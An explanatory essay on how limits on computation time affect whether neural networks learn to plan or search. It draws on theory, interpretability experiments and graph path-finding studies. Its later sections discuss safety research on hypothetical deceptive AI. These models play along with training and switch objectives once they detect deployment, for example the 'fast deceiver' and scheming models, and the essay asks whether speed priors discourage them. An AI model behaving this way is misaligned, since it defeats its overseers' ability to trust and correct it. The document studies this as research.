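# Computation-time limits and how neural networks learn to plan several steps ahead

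## What planning costs a network, and three ways its time can be limited

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It turns an input, such as a chess position or a sentence, into an output, such as a move or the next word. In many tasks, the best move now depends on what could happen several moves later, and working that out takes computation. Networks usually have limited time to compute. The limit may leave too little time for planning, or it may make planning not worth the time it takes. Either way, it can change what a network learns to do.

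Psychologists make a similar distinction between habits and plans. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes a habit as a value stored in a look-up table, which takes little computation to use but is slow to adapt when circumstances change. Planning uses a model of the world to work out consequences, which takes more computation but adapts faster.

A plan is a sequence of future actions that a network represents internally, or writes out, before taking them. Look-ahead means using information about later states or moves to choose the present one. Search is a more demanding form of look-ahead, in which the network generates several candidate plans, evaluates them and chooses the best. A policy is any rule that picks actions, and a reflex policy maps a situation straight to an action, using no look-ahead when it acts.

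Good play alone doesn't show whether a network plans or searches. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) give the example of a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once. Forks are often strong, and a network could learn to play them from their shape on the board without considering any replies. A network might also plan without searching, by recalling one route and following it. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network trained on a box-pushing puzzle. They found a plan that guides the network's moves but very little evidence that the network compares rival plans.

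Speed is also a poor guide to whether a network looks ahead. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) uses "reflex policy" for a single run of a network, about two milliseconds long, that supplies moves while a slower search program works in the background. Jenner's chess network also answers in a single run, but it shows signs of looking ahead within that run.

### Where serial computation comes from

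A neural network computes in layers, each of which transforms a set of numbers and passes the result to the next. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass. Thousands of calculations within a layer can run at the same time, but a layer cannot start until the one before it has finished.

The transformer, the design behind essentially all large language models, follows this pattern. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), explains that each layer holds one list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), and that a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the others. The design fixes the number of layers, so a hard question gets as many as an easy one.

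Recurrence lets a network compute more steps with the same layers by feeding their output back in as input. The Sokoban network applies three layers three times before each move, for nine layers of computation in sequence.

Language models can also add steps by writing one token at a time, since the model appends each new token to its input and runs again. When the tokens spell out reasoning before the answer, researchers call them a chain of thought. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, point out that a longer prompt makes the computation wider but never deeper, and that only a generated token fed back into the model adds depth. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that T chain-of-thought steps let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. According to *The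 Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little to what a transformer can solve, while one that grows in proportion to the input's length adds much more.

Serial depth is the number of computation steps that must happen one after another before the output, while total work counts every step, including simultaneous ones. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but only three rounds if pairs are added simultaneously. Combining n numbers this way takes about log₂ n rounds. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use this kind of counting to calculate an upper bound on a language model's serial depth between one token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the bound is 11,662 elementary operations in sequence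 at the longest input the model accepts.

More processors save time only on steps that don't depend on each other. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. Extra solvers speed up an easy puzzle, where many blanks can be filled independently, but help little with a hard one, where each blank depends on others. Designers can often make a network wider instead of deeper, but the width required may grow exponentially.

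Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, compare adding depth with adding width for problems such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network of links. Depth needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's size. If only width grew, it would have to grow faster than any fixed power of that size, under standard conjectures. In their construction, 32 layers are enough for 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion.

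How far these theorems apply to real networks is debatable. They mostly describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes that one bound takes effect only at astronomically long inputs. Liu and colleagues concede that a problem may be serial in its worst cases and still allow parallel shortcuts in most cases that arise in practice. But trained networks do run out of depth on short inputs. He and colleagues asked small transformers, most with four layers, for the net result of 8 to 128 successive shuffles of five objects. Networks trained to write down each intermediate result solved sequences of every length. Without written steps, accuracy fell to chance as the sequences grew.

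### A worked example: 729 futures

Suppose a network has three options at each of six steps and can perfectly predict each option's result. Exhaustive look-ahead then covers 3⁶ = 729 sequences. Many of them share their opening moves, so the full tree contains 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092 simulated moves. Picking the best of the 729 outcomes takes another 728 comparisons, for a total of 1,820 operations.

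A network that checks the sequences one at a time needs 1,820 operations in series. A network wide enough to follow every branch at once needs six rounds to simulate the moves and ten rounds of pairwise comparisons to find the best sequence, so it does the same work in 16 serial steps. A network that has memorised the answer can skip both the simulation and the comparisons.

| Method | Total work when acting | Serial depth | What it requires |
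|---|---|---|---|
| Visit sequences in turn | 1,820 operations | 1,820 | time |
| Visit them side by side | 1,820 operations | 16 | room for 729 simulations at once |
| Recall a memorised answer | 1 look-up | 1 | a stored answer for every situation |

Doubling the horizon to 12 steps raises the number of sequences to 531,441. Side-by-side look-ahead needs only 32 rounds, but it needs 729 times as much space as it did for 6 steps. Going through the sequences in turn takes too long for almost any deadline. Recall is as quick as before, but it can require a very large table. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, a complete table has more than a billion entries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to rule out such tables when they defined serial depth, because a big enough table can replace any computation.

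Practical planners search only part of the tree. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* observes that even the best supercomputer cannot expand the chess tree to the end of the game. Chess programs therefore estimate the value of positions partway down. A trained network can likewise combine methods, using a rough learned judgement to narrow the options and a little look-ahead to choose among those that remain.

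### What training does, and two separate questions

Training determines which mixture a network ends up with. It usually starts from random weights. The error E measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, and calculus gives the direction to move each weight w to reduce E. Gradient descent then makes many small changes to every weight, each following the rule w ← w − η ∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size.

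Reinforcement learning is used for tasks without a list of right answers. The network acts and receives a number called a reward, and training makes actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The Sokoban network earned 10 points for finishing a level and lost 0.1 for every step. Because rewards of this kind depend on results, a memorised response earns as much as a careful search that leads to the same moves.

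So even if a network can carry out a plan within its limit, training may not find the procedure. For example, in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can detect connections up to 3ᴸ links long. But when too many of the training examples contained longer connections, training strengthened a shortcut based on how many links each point has.

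The gap seems to be common. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that transformers can easily express functions composed of many steps, but that many experiments have found such functions hard to learn by gradient descent. The theoretical evidence is weaker, because existing proofs typically show only that some worst-case function in a family is hard to learn, and we can infer little from that about any particular function.

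### Three kinds of limit

A fixed cap comes from the network's design, such as a set number of layers, or from the test, such as a ban on written reasoning. Training under a fixed cap doesn't reward the network for using less computation than the cap allows, just as a school exam gives no extra marks for finishing early. But the network cannot carry out a procedure that needs more serial steps than the cap allows, however large the reward.

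A penalty on computation subtracts some reward for each extra step, token or moment spent thinking. Decision theorists define the value of computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the penalty for computing. If one more step of thought raises the expected reward by 0.3 and the penalty is 0.1, the step is worth taking; if it raises the reward by only 0.05, it is not. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* says many studies suggest that people roughly follow this rule, though it adds that some work disputes this. The claim that time penalties discourage networks from learning to search is about this kind of limit.

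In a moving environment, the situation changes while the network is computing. Similarly, someone who takes too long to work out the best route to the bus stop may miss the bus. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the environment pauses while the network selects an action, as *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out.

*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses a single number, the update interval, to describe an environment that does not wait for the network. Each time the interval ends, the environment advances, with the network's action if one is ready and with no action otherwise. If the interval is long enough, this is equivalent to an ordinary environment, which waits for the network to act.

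Muppidi and colleagues distinguish an environment that changes while the agent thinks from an explicit penalty on thinking time. In a changing environment, the agent loses no points for thinking, but the delay changes the state in which its action takes effect. The effect of a delay therefore depends on the circumstances. A second's thought does no harm on an empty road but can do a great deal in front of a car. Speed chess is a mixed case because the board stays the same while the player thinks, but the clock keeps running. The player has a fixed amount of time for the whole game, so a minute spent on one move leaves a minute less for the rest.

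### Looking for plans inside a network

Researchers cannot tell a plan from a reflex by behaviour alone, so they examine a network's activations, the numbers its layers produce during a forward pass. They train a simple model, called a probe, to predict something from those activations, such as the move the network will make two turns later. If the probe predicts well on new positions, the activations contain that information in a form a simple model can read.

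A probe's success at predicting what a network will do is weaker evidence of planning than it sounds. The probe may be working out the answer itself. To check for this, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained comparison probes on the raw puzzle and counted only the improvement over those probes as evidence. The network's future outputs may also be predictable without any planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, even though nobody would say that the model plans them.

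A network's activations may contain information about the future that the network doesn't use. A causal intervention tests for use by changing the activations and observing the output. Jenner and colleagues use a version called activation patching. They run the chess network on one position, then on a slightly altered position that has a different best move. They copy the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run and let the forward pass finish. If the network's preference between moves shifts sharply, the activations at that square and layer held information the network needed.

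The two methods can give very different results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet and probed them at the line break, before the models had written any of the second line. In the largest model of each of three families, the probe predicted the coming rhyme better at the line break than one word later. They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of its completions. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, because they kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

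Interventions can also miss information that a network uses. In the same experiment, Ma and Rui patched Gemma's attention heads (the units that carry information between positions) one at a time at the line break and measured no effect. Patching five of them together redirected 46% of the completions. A failed patch on one component is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores the information, since several components may carry it together.

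## The argument that time penalties discourage learned search

The idea that time penalties discourage networks from learning to search comes from AI safety research. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* when training would produce a network that runs its own search. Such a network ranks its options by an objective that nobody wrote down. Training selects networks for their results, so it can keep an objective that gives good results in training but bad ones elsewhere. If penalising computation time made learned search rarer, it could make this problem rarer too.

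Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is an optimizer. The definition depends on the process inside the system, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. A network that has learned to search is a mesa-optimizer, while one that recalls a single good plan is not.

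### Why search is short but slow

Training can find good actions in advance and build them into the network as reflexes, or it can produce a network that works out what to do each time it acts. Hubinger and colleagues observe that developers usually use far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favours finding good actions in advance.

That becomes expensive when situations vary a lot, and they illustrate why with a toy model. Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. Teaching the network to search uses up f(x) of those bits, and the network can then supply x bits of its own in whatever situation it meets. Training has to divide its remaining effort among all N situations, so each one gets a total of

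(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Say P is 1,000, and it takes 500 bits to teach a search worth 10. With 10 situations, reflexes alone give each situation 100 bits, and learning to search lowers the total to 60. With 100 situations, reflexes give each one 10 bits, and learning to search raises the total to 15. The break-even point is 50 situations. A limit on computing time restricts x. If the network had time for only 2 bits of search, and learning to search cost as much as before, the break-even point would rise to 250.

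Search has a further advantage when situations have something in common, as they usually do, because one short program can cover them all. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long maze, where listing every turn takes a long description but a program that finds a path through any maze can be fairly short. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze. They expect almost all training methods to favour simplicity to some degree, partly because designers build in constraints such as shared weights, and partly because networks tend to fit simple functions.

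Search is slow to run, so a time penalty favours working things out in advance and storing the results as rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues therefore hypothesise that penalising time discourages learned search, whereas penalising description length encourages it. They support this with reasoning alone. They also conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer, but they describe this as speculative. They expect a time penalty to discourage search less in networks with memory, because a network that can store intermediate results doesn't have to finish its search before its next output.

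### A complication: quick objectives

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a time penalty may make learned search rarer, but that when search does arise, the penalty favours objectives that are quick to compute.

Their analogy is human evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes the calculation unnecessary. Avoiding pain and finding food helped humans reproduce in the environment where they evolved, but people's goals can also lead them away from reproducing, as when they decide not to have children. A network under time pressure might similarly pursue a proxy for what its developers rewarded, because the proxy takes less computation.

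A time penalty could therefore leave fewer networks that search, but a larger share of those might have the wrong objective. The argument doesn't show which effect is bigger.

### How heavily the speed prior penalises time

The strength of a time penalty depends on how much running time counts as much as one bit of program length. The speed prior is the best-known way to set this trade-off. A prior assigns probabilities to possibilities before any data are seen, and a simplicity prior gives higher probability to whatever a short program can produce. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, instead assumes that whatever generates our observations has limited computing resources. He proposes that the total probability of everything that takes longer than time t to compute should be at most inversely proportional to t.

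Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a version in which a program of length |p| bits that runs for t steps has a cost of

|p| + log₂ t

and a weight of 2^(−|p|) / t. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) still defines the speed prior by program length and the logarithm of running time.

Under this formula, doubling the running time adds the same penalty as one extra bit of length. A program that is 100 bits shorter, or about 12 characters of text, can therefore run 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) times longer with the same total penalty. If the longer program finished in a nanosecond, the shorter one could run for 40 trillion years. Schmidhuber's original version penalizes running time even less relative to length. Filan and colleagues show that it effectively counts length twice, so a program 100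 bits shorter can run 2²⁰⁰ times longer.

The penalty becomes decisive if the gap in running time keeps growing. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* shows that if a fast program can produce a sequence, a long enough stretch of that sequence is very unlikely to have come from a much slower program.

If the time penalty is one bit per doubling of running time, brute-force search has roughly no effect on the sum of program length and penalty. Suppose a program leaves out k bits of the answer and tries all 2ᵏ possibilities instead. It is k bits shorter but takes about 2ᵏ times as long, which adds about k bits of penalty, so the total hardly changes. Any search more efficient than brute force lowers the total. A penalty of two bits per doubling would rule out brute force but still favour a search that finds the k bits in fewer than 2^(k/2) steps.

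A penalty proportional to time itself is much steeper. At one bit per operation, 100 bits buys only 100 extra operations. The earlier example of 729 futures shows what difference this makes. Looking ahead through all of them took 1,820 operations. Suppose that the program for doing so is 500 bits long, and that the alternative is a table of the best first move in each situation. With three options, each entry takes about 1.58 bits. Search becomes cheaper than the table once there are enough situations:

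| Penalty on time | Cost of search | Situations needed for search to be cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 bits | 316 |
| One bit per doubling (speed prior) | 511 bits | 323 |
| One bit per operation | 2,320 bits | 1,464 |

The speed prior hardly changes the threshold. The steeper penalty raises it more than fourfold, but a task described by 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion possible situations, far more than any of these thresholds. A time penalty of this size would favour the table only if there were few situations. Good shortcuts could change that, since they might cover many situations with far fewer bits than a table.

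The effect also depends on whether the penalty applies to total work or to serial depth. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, counts both as speed priors in *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022). Exploring the 729 futures in parallel takes only 16 serial steps, so at one bit per serial step the search would total 516 bits, barely more than under the speed prior. A penalty on depth alone therefore does little to discourage search that a network can run in parallel, as transformer layers sometimes can.

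### Could the fastest program still contain search?

One form of the argument assumes that training could find the most efficient solution to a problem. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, asked whether the smallest logic circuit that solves a problem could contain an optimizer with aims of its own. He suspected that it couldn't, because if a circuit had to reason that it should make good predictions before making them, a smaller circuit could make them without that reasoning.

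Hubinger argued the opposite in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). He was concerned with deceptive models, which perform well in training only because that helps them pursue a different objective later. He starts with a large set of tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". He assumes that the most efficient way to handle all of them is to search for a model that fits the data and then run it, as engineers do. He also assumes that on at least one of the tasks, this search finds a deceptive model.

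The next step is to combine all the tasks into one. By assumption, the smallest circuit that solves this combined task searches for models, so it will find and run the deceptive model when the bad task comes up. Making the circuit as small as possible doesn't prevent this, because the quickest search takes a model that is easy to find, which may not be the fastest to run.

In the discussion below the essay, a critic asked why the circuit wouldn't hard-code the policies that its search would find, then identify the task and apply the right policy without searching. Hubinger replied that a circuit's size includes its width, so a huge table of policies would make the circuit very large. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex function, which is roughly a bowl-shaped curve. He thought that with enough different functions, it would be hard to beat a procedure that starts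 somewhere and moves downhill. The critic accepted that a table would fail on an unlimited set of inputs, but still expected the best solution to be a collection of very good heuristics.

Another commenter noticed that the formal proof uses no property of deception and doesn't require the circuit to search. The proof would work equally well for any other behaviour, so it gives no independent reason to expect deception or search. The argument depends on whether the most efficient solution to some realistic set of tasks involves learning. Hubinger expects the smallest circuit to be a look-up table until there are enough learning problems to make the table larger than a learning algorithm.

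The critic's objection is strongest when the network could have learned the answer during training. It is weaker when the network gets crucial information only as it acts, such as the shape of a new bowl or the layout of a new maze. A time penalty can encourage heuristics for such cases, but training can't compute the answer to a problem that hasn't come up yet.

### Would a time penalty discourage deception?

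Some researchers hope that a time penalty would discourage deceptive search in particular. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) explains that deceptive programs must spend computation planning their deception, so training that favours programs that use less computation may avoid selecting them.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) works this out by comparing three programs, all of which search:

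- An honest program stores a good approximation of the training objective and pursues it.
- A slow deceiver stores a very simple objective of its own. In every episode it has to work out again that it should play along with training, and what training rewards.
- A fast deceiver stores both objectives, along with a test for whether training is over. For example, it might check whether anyone has factored a number that is currently too large to factor.

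The fast deceiver is both longer and slower than the honest program, so any mixture of penalties on length and time favors the honest program. The slow deceiver is shorter than the honest program but slower, so which of the two is favored depends on how heavily time is penalized relative to length. The essay argues that storing a useful fact usually incurs a smaller total penalty than working it out again, but acknowledges that this intuition is vague.

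The speed prior would give little protection. If the slow deceiver's simpler objective saved 100 bits, its extra reasoning would have to multiply its running time by 2¹⁰⁰ to cancel out the saving, because each doubling adds only one bit to the penalty. The essay's practical proposal is much stricter. Developers would start training with very few rounds of computation per action and add more only until the network performed well. In theory, the honest program would succeed before the slow deceiver had enough time to. Because this method caps computation, developers would not have to choose a penalty for each step.

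Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, tried to estimate how much computation time deception takes. He imagined a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. If it took ten steps to decide to play along with training, those steps would be about 0.1% of its computation. He compared this with the extra parameters needed to represent a more complicated goal such as honesty, which he put at no more than a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001%. His best guess was that the extra time matters more, but he thought that both differences could easily be too small to matter given the randomness of training.

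That conclusion depends on treating a percentage of computation as comparable to a percentage of parameters. Under the speed prior, it would be reversed. Running for 0.1% longer adds a penalty of about 0.0014 bits, while a millionth of a trillion parameters is a million parameters. If each parameter counted as just one bit, the prior would favor the simpler goal by a huge margin. There is no obvious reason to think real training weighs time against parameters as the speed prior does, and no established reason to compare percentages either. Until someone measures how training weighs the two, Carlsmith's figures are better evidence of how much extra time is needed than of whether time or parameters matter more.

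Carlsmith also warns that his estimate may not apply to networks that have memory or can do the extra reasoning in parallel. Hubinger similarly argues in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a deceptive model could work out the training objective once, store it, and afterwards use computation only to look it up. If a fast program runs its own search for other programs, that inner search may favour whatever is simple and easy to find, which would undo the time penalty's protection.

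Strong time penalties can also make a network generalise badly. Hubinger imagines training a model to simulate balls bouncing in a box, where most balls only hit their neighbours. The fastest program checks only for collisions between neighbours, so it fails as soon as the balls start to mix. He adds that more varied training data would prevent this, and that the problem may be small if training favours a sensible mixture of speed and simplicity.

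Another critic doubted that the three programs resemble anything gradient descent would produce, because they all contain a general search routine that works equally well with any goal. If a network's goals and its methods for reaching them develop together, we can't compare programs by swapping one goal for another. The essay's author replied that the programs were only simplified illustrations of the trade-off.

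### Does ordinary training penalise time?

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* acknowledges that an ordinary network has a fixed limit on computation time, so gradient descent does not directly reward saving time. Readers pointed to designs that let a network learn when to stop computing, but these need a special mechanism.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues that search in such a network still uses computation that could go to better heuristics. It describes training as finding the best approximate solution within a fixed amount of computation, for example 50 serial steps with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. This tradeoff can discourage search as effectively as an explicit penalty, but only when the heuristics would make better use of the same computation. A network with spare layers gives up little by using them for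 search.

The same essay also questions whether training favours short programs. Its author thinks that gradient descent favours networks with small weights, which needn't correspond to short programs. A network with billions of parameters has room for long lists of heuristics. If this is right, search loses its main advantage but still has to compete for computation. Christiano, however, thinks that almost all realistic training methods strongly favour simplicity, for instance because networks reuse the same weights in many places. The essay's author expects an exception for tasks such as random mazes, which offer few regularities for heuristics to exploit. Even a modest preference for simplicity could lead a network to learn search there.

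Part of this disagreement is about words. The essay uses "search" to mean evaluating many candidates and returning the best one. By that standard, people solving a problem barely search, since they may consider only a few dozen possibilities. One critic uses the word for any general method that takes a problem and returns a solution, however few candidates it examines. A heuristic that narrows a decision to two good plans and compares them would therefore support the critic's view but hardly count against the essay's.

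Search may also be especially hard for gradient descent to find. Hubinger and colleagues point out that much of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. So if a trained network doesn't search, that doesn't prove that a time penalty prevented it.

Developers themselves create some pressure to limit computation time. They choose the number of layers and rounds of computation, and a slower network gets fewer training episodes on a fixed budget. Hubinger notes that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform about equally well, so developers may be able to reduce depth considerably without losing much performance.

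### Predictions that experiments can check

If a fixed cap on computation discourages look-ahead only because look-ahead uses up the available layers, networks with layers to spare should learn to look ahead wherever it improves their results. Removing layers should also hurt performance most on problems that need the longest chains of steps. If networks learn shortcuts even when they have enough layers, the obstacle is more likely to be that gradient descent has trouble finding look-ahead, or that look-ahead gives little advantage on the training data.

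Networks that train on a few recurring situations should tend to memorise, while those that constantly face new ones should rely more on look-ahead or search. Longer training should also be able to replace some of the search that a system would otherwise do when it acts, but this should get harder as situations become more varied.

When a network is explicitly penalized for thinking, raising the penalty should first eliminate the thinking that improves its decisions least, so a moderate penalty should make the network think more selectively but not stop thinking altogether. If there is no penalty and the network has memory, extra time should improve its plans. In an environment that keeps changing while the network thinks, a well-trained network should do its thinking when little is happening.

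The prediction about quick objectives is the hardest to test. Researchers would have to identify the objective a network uses to choose between plans, as well as finding a plan inside it, and then check whether a time penalty changes that objective.

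## Path-finding on graphs: what a few layers can do and what training finds

The predictions about fixed caps are easiest to test on puzzles where researchers control how far ahead a network has to look. One such puzzle uses a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) and the links between them (edges). The network receives a list of the edges, a start and a goal, and has to name the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. If it must answer in one forward pass, its number of layers limits how many steps of computation it can do in sequence.

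Many reasoning problems have this form. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about proofs. Suppose mammals have fur, animals with fur shed, mammals are warm-blooded, and warm-blooded animals can shiver. To prove that Alice, a mammal, can shiver, the first step has to be "Alice is warm-blooded", not "Alice has fur". A reasoner who knows only these rules has to follow each statement to see where it leads.

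### A puzzle without local clues

On many graphs, a network could do fairly well with a rule of thumb, such as moving to the neighbour with the most links. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, proposed the star graph, on which no such rule works. Several branches of equal length run outwards from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them.

For example, suppose the start is 7, the goal is 8, and the list of edges is

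1–8, 7–2, 9–4, 7–5, 6–0, 3–9, 7–3, 5–1, 2–6.

The network has to choose between 2, 3 and 5. Each has two links and begins a branch of the same length. The labels and the order of the list are random, so neither gives any information, and a guess is right one time in three. To do better, the network has to connect one of the three to the goal, for instance by tracing back from 8 to 1 and from 1 to 5, which is next to the start.

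Tracing backwards from the goal is simpler than searching forwards, because each step has only one link to follow. A network that works forwards has to follow every branch at once or try them in turn. Branches must be at least three links long to test look-ahead, because with two links the answer would be the goal's neighbour, which a single look-up would find.

On less regular graphs, a puzzle can require less look-ahead than the distance to the goal. If every wrong branch ends after two steps, a network can rule them all out at that point, however far the goal is. Saparov and colleagues therefore define look-ahead as the distance to the goal or the length of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter.

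### How layers can merge what they have found

A network that traces back one link at a time needs 16 sequential steps when the goal is 16 links away. Saparov and colleagues found that trained transformers had learned a method that needs far fewer. For each vertex, the network stores a set of other vertices reachable from it. Each layer uses attention to find a vertex at the far edge of that set, then merges the two vertices' sets. If both sets reach equally far, the merged set reaches twice as far.

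Take a path that runs from vertex 0 to vertex 16, and suppose that an earlier layer has already stored each vertex's immediate successor. The sets then grow like this:

| Stage | Reach | Set at vertex 0 | Set at vertex 1 | Set at vertex 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successors stored | 1 | 0–1 | 1–2 | 8–9 |
| First merge | 2 | 0–2 | 1–3 | 8–10 |
| Second merge | 4 | 0–4 | 1–5 | 8–12 |
| Third merge | 8 | 0–8 | 1–9 | 8–16 |
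| Fourth merge | 16 | 0–16 | 1–16 | 8–16 |

The fourth merge joins vertex 0's set, which ends at 8, with vertex 8's set, which ends at 16. The same merge adds the goal to vertex 1's set, so the network can choose vertex 1 over the start's other neighbours. A path of 32 links would take one more merge, whereas tracing it back would take 16 more steps.

The method saves time by doing more work, as side-by-side look-ahead did with the 729 futures. The network performs four merges at each of 17 vertices, 68 in total, and also merges sets for every vertex on the wrong branches, whereas tracing back needs only about 16 look-ups.

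To identify this method, Saparov and colleagues disturbed a trained network's attention one connection at a time and noted which disturbances changed the answer. They then altered parts of the input to see what information each important connection depended on. They counted a puzzle as explained only if an unbroken chain of merges linked every vertex on the path to the answer. Merging explained nearly all of the 2,000 puzzles they examined, and they found no such chains when they applied the same analysis to an untrained network. The network may also use other methods or rules of thumb on some puzzles, since this analysis would not rule them out.

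### How far k layers can look

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that merging of this kind lets a small number of layers look a long way ahead. For any k of at least 3, they show how to build a transformer with k layers and a look-ahead horizon of

1 + 2^(k−3).

The first layer joins the two ends of each edge and copies the goal to every position. The second collects each vertex's neighbours. The next k − 3 layers each double the reach of the stored sets, and the last layer picks a move. The extra 1 in the formula is the move from the current vertex to its neighbour. Four layers give a horizon of 3 steps, six layers 9 steps, and ten layers 129 steps. The 16-step path above needs seven layers, which give a horizon of 17.

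The theorem does not guarantee that the network finds the shortest route. The network in the proof writes out its moves one at a time and follows depth-first search, going down one branch until it ends and then backing up to try another. Before each move, it checks which unvisited neighbours are close enough to the goal to fall within the horizon, and it moves to the first of these in a fixed order, even if another is closer. Ma and Sojoudi give an example with three vertices, in which the start links to the goal and to an intermediate vertex that also links to the goal. Both neighbours pass the check, so if the intermediate vertex comes first in the order, the network takes two moves to reach the goal instead of one.

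A longer horizon doesn't guarantee a much quicker search either. When the goal is beyond the horizon, the network falls back on ordinary depth-first search and may explore a long dead end first. Ma and Sojoudi do prove a guarantee for a stricter rule, which always moves to the neighbour with the shortest remaining path whenever one is within the horizon. If the start can reach n vertices, including itself, and the horizon is L, then in the worst case the shortest path is only

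(L + 1) / (2n − L − 3)

of the number of moves the search makes, as long as n is at least L + 2. With 1,000 vertices and a horizon of 9, that is 0.5%. With a horizon of 129 it is 7%, because a goal 130 links away can take 1,868 moves to reach. Ma and Sojoudi do not claim that their k-layer transformer follows this stricter rule.

The construction also needs a network whose width grows in proportion to the number of vertices. So it shows that a few layers are enough if the network is wide enough for the graph.

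### Where too few layers are a real limit

Ma and Sojoudi prove that on graphs with many edges, a one-layer transformer needs a size that grows with the square of the number of vertices, even for the simpler task of finding where the one edge leaving a given vertex leads. Size here means the number of attention heads times width times numerical precision. With two layers, a size only slightly more than proportional to the number of vertices is enough for a complete depth-first search.

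This is because a single attention layer has to send information to the final position in one step, before any layer has matched the two ends of each edge. The final position therefore has to receive enough information to reconstruct almost the whole list. Two layers avoid this because the first can attach each edge's source to its destination, and the second can then look up the edge it needs.

No fixed number of layers is enough for graphs of every size, because the depth needed grows logarithmically, as described earlier. Ma and Sojoudi cite proofs that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve for inputs of any size, using gates that count how many of their inputs are on. Computer scientists widely believe that deciding whether a path exists is outside this class.

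However, logarithms grow slowly, and the experiments below use graphs with a few dozen vertices. The trained networks usually have six or more layers, so the number of layers alone should not prevent them from looking far enough ahead.

### What training finds depends on the puzzles

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can produce a graph-searching network, but only for the two-layer version, which looks no further than the current vertex's neighbours. They kept the first layer fixed and trained part of the second on written searches of one specially designed graph, with its labels shuffled each time. The trained network then searched other graphs of the same size correctly. The proof does not cover the layers that double the reach, so the evidence that training can find them is experimental.

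Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on graphs of up to 41 vertices, generating new puzzles continually so that the network could not memorise them. Each network saw 883 million examples. They compared three ways of generating puzzles:

- Random graphs, made by drawing edges at random between vertices. Most needed a look-ahead of only 1 or 2, and look-aheads above 6 almost never came up.
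- Star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of branches.
- Balanced graphs, in which every look-ahead came up equally often. These had wrong branches at least as long as the right one, plus extra vertices and edges that made simple rules of thumb useless.

The network trained on random graphs was unreliable at longer look-aheads, including a look-ahead of 5, which it had occasionally seen in training. The network trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on random ones. The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds. All three networks had the same number of layers, so the difference came from the training graphs, and a network gains little from learning to look ahead if its training graphs rarely require it.

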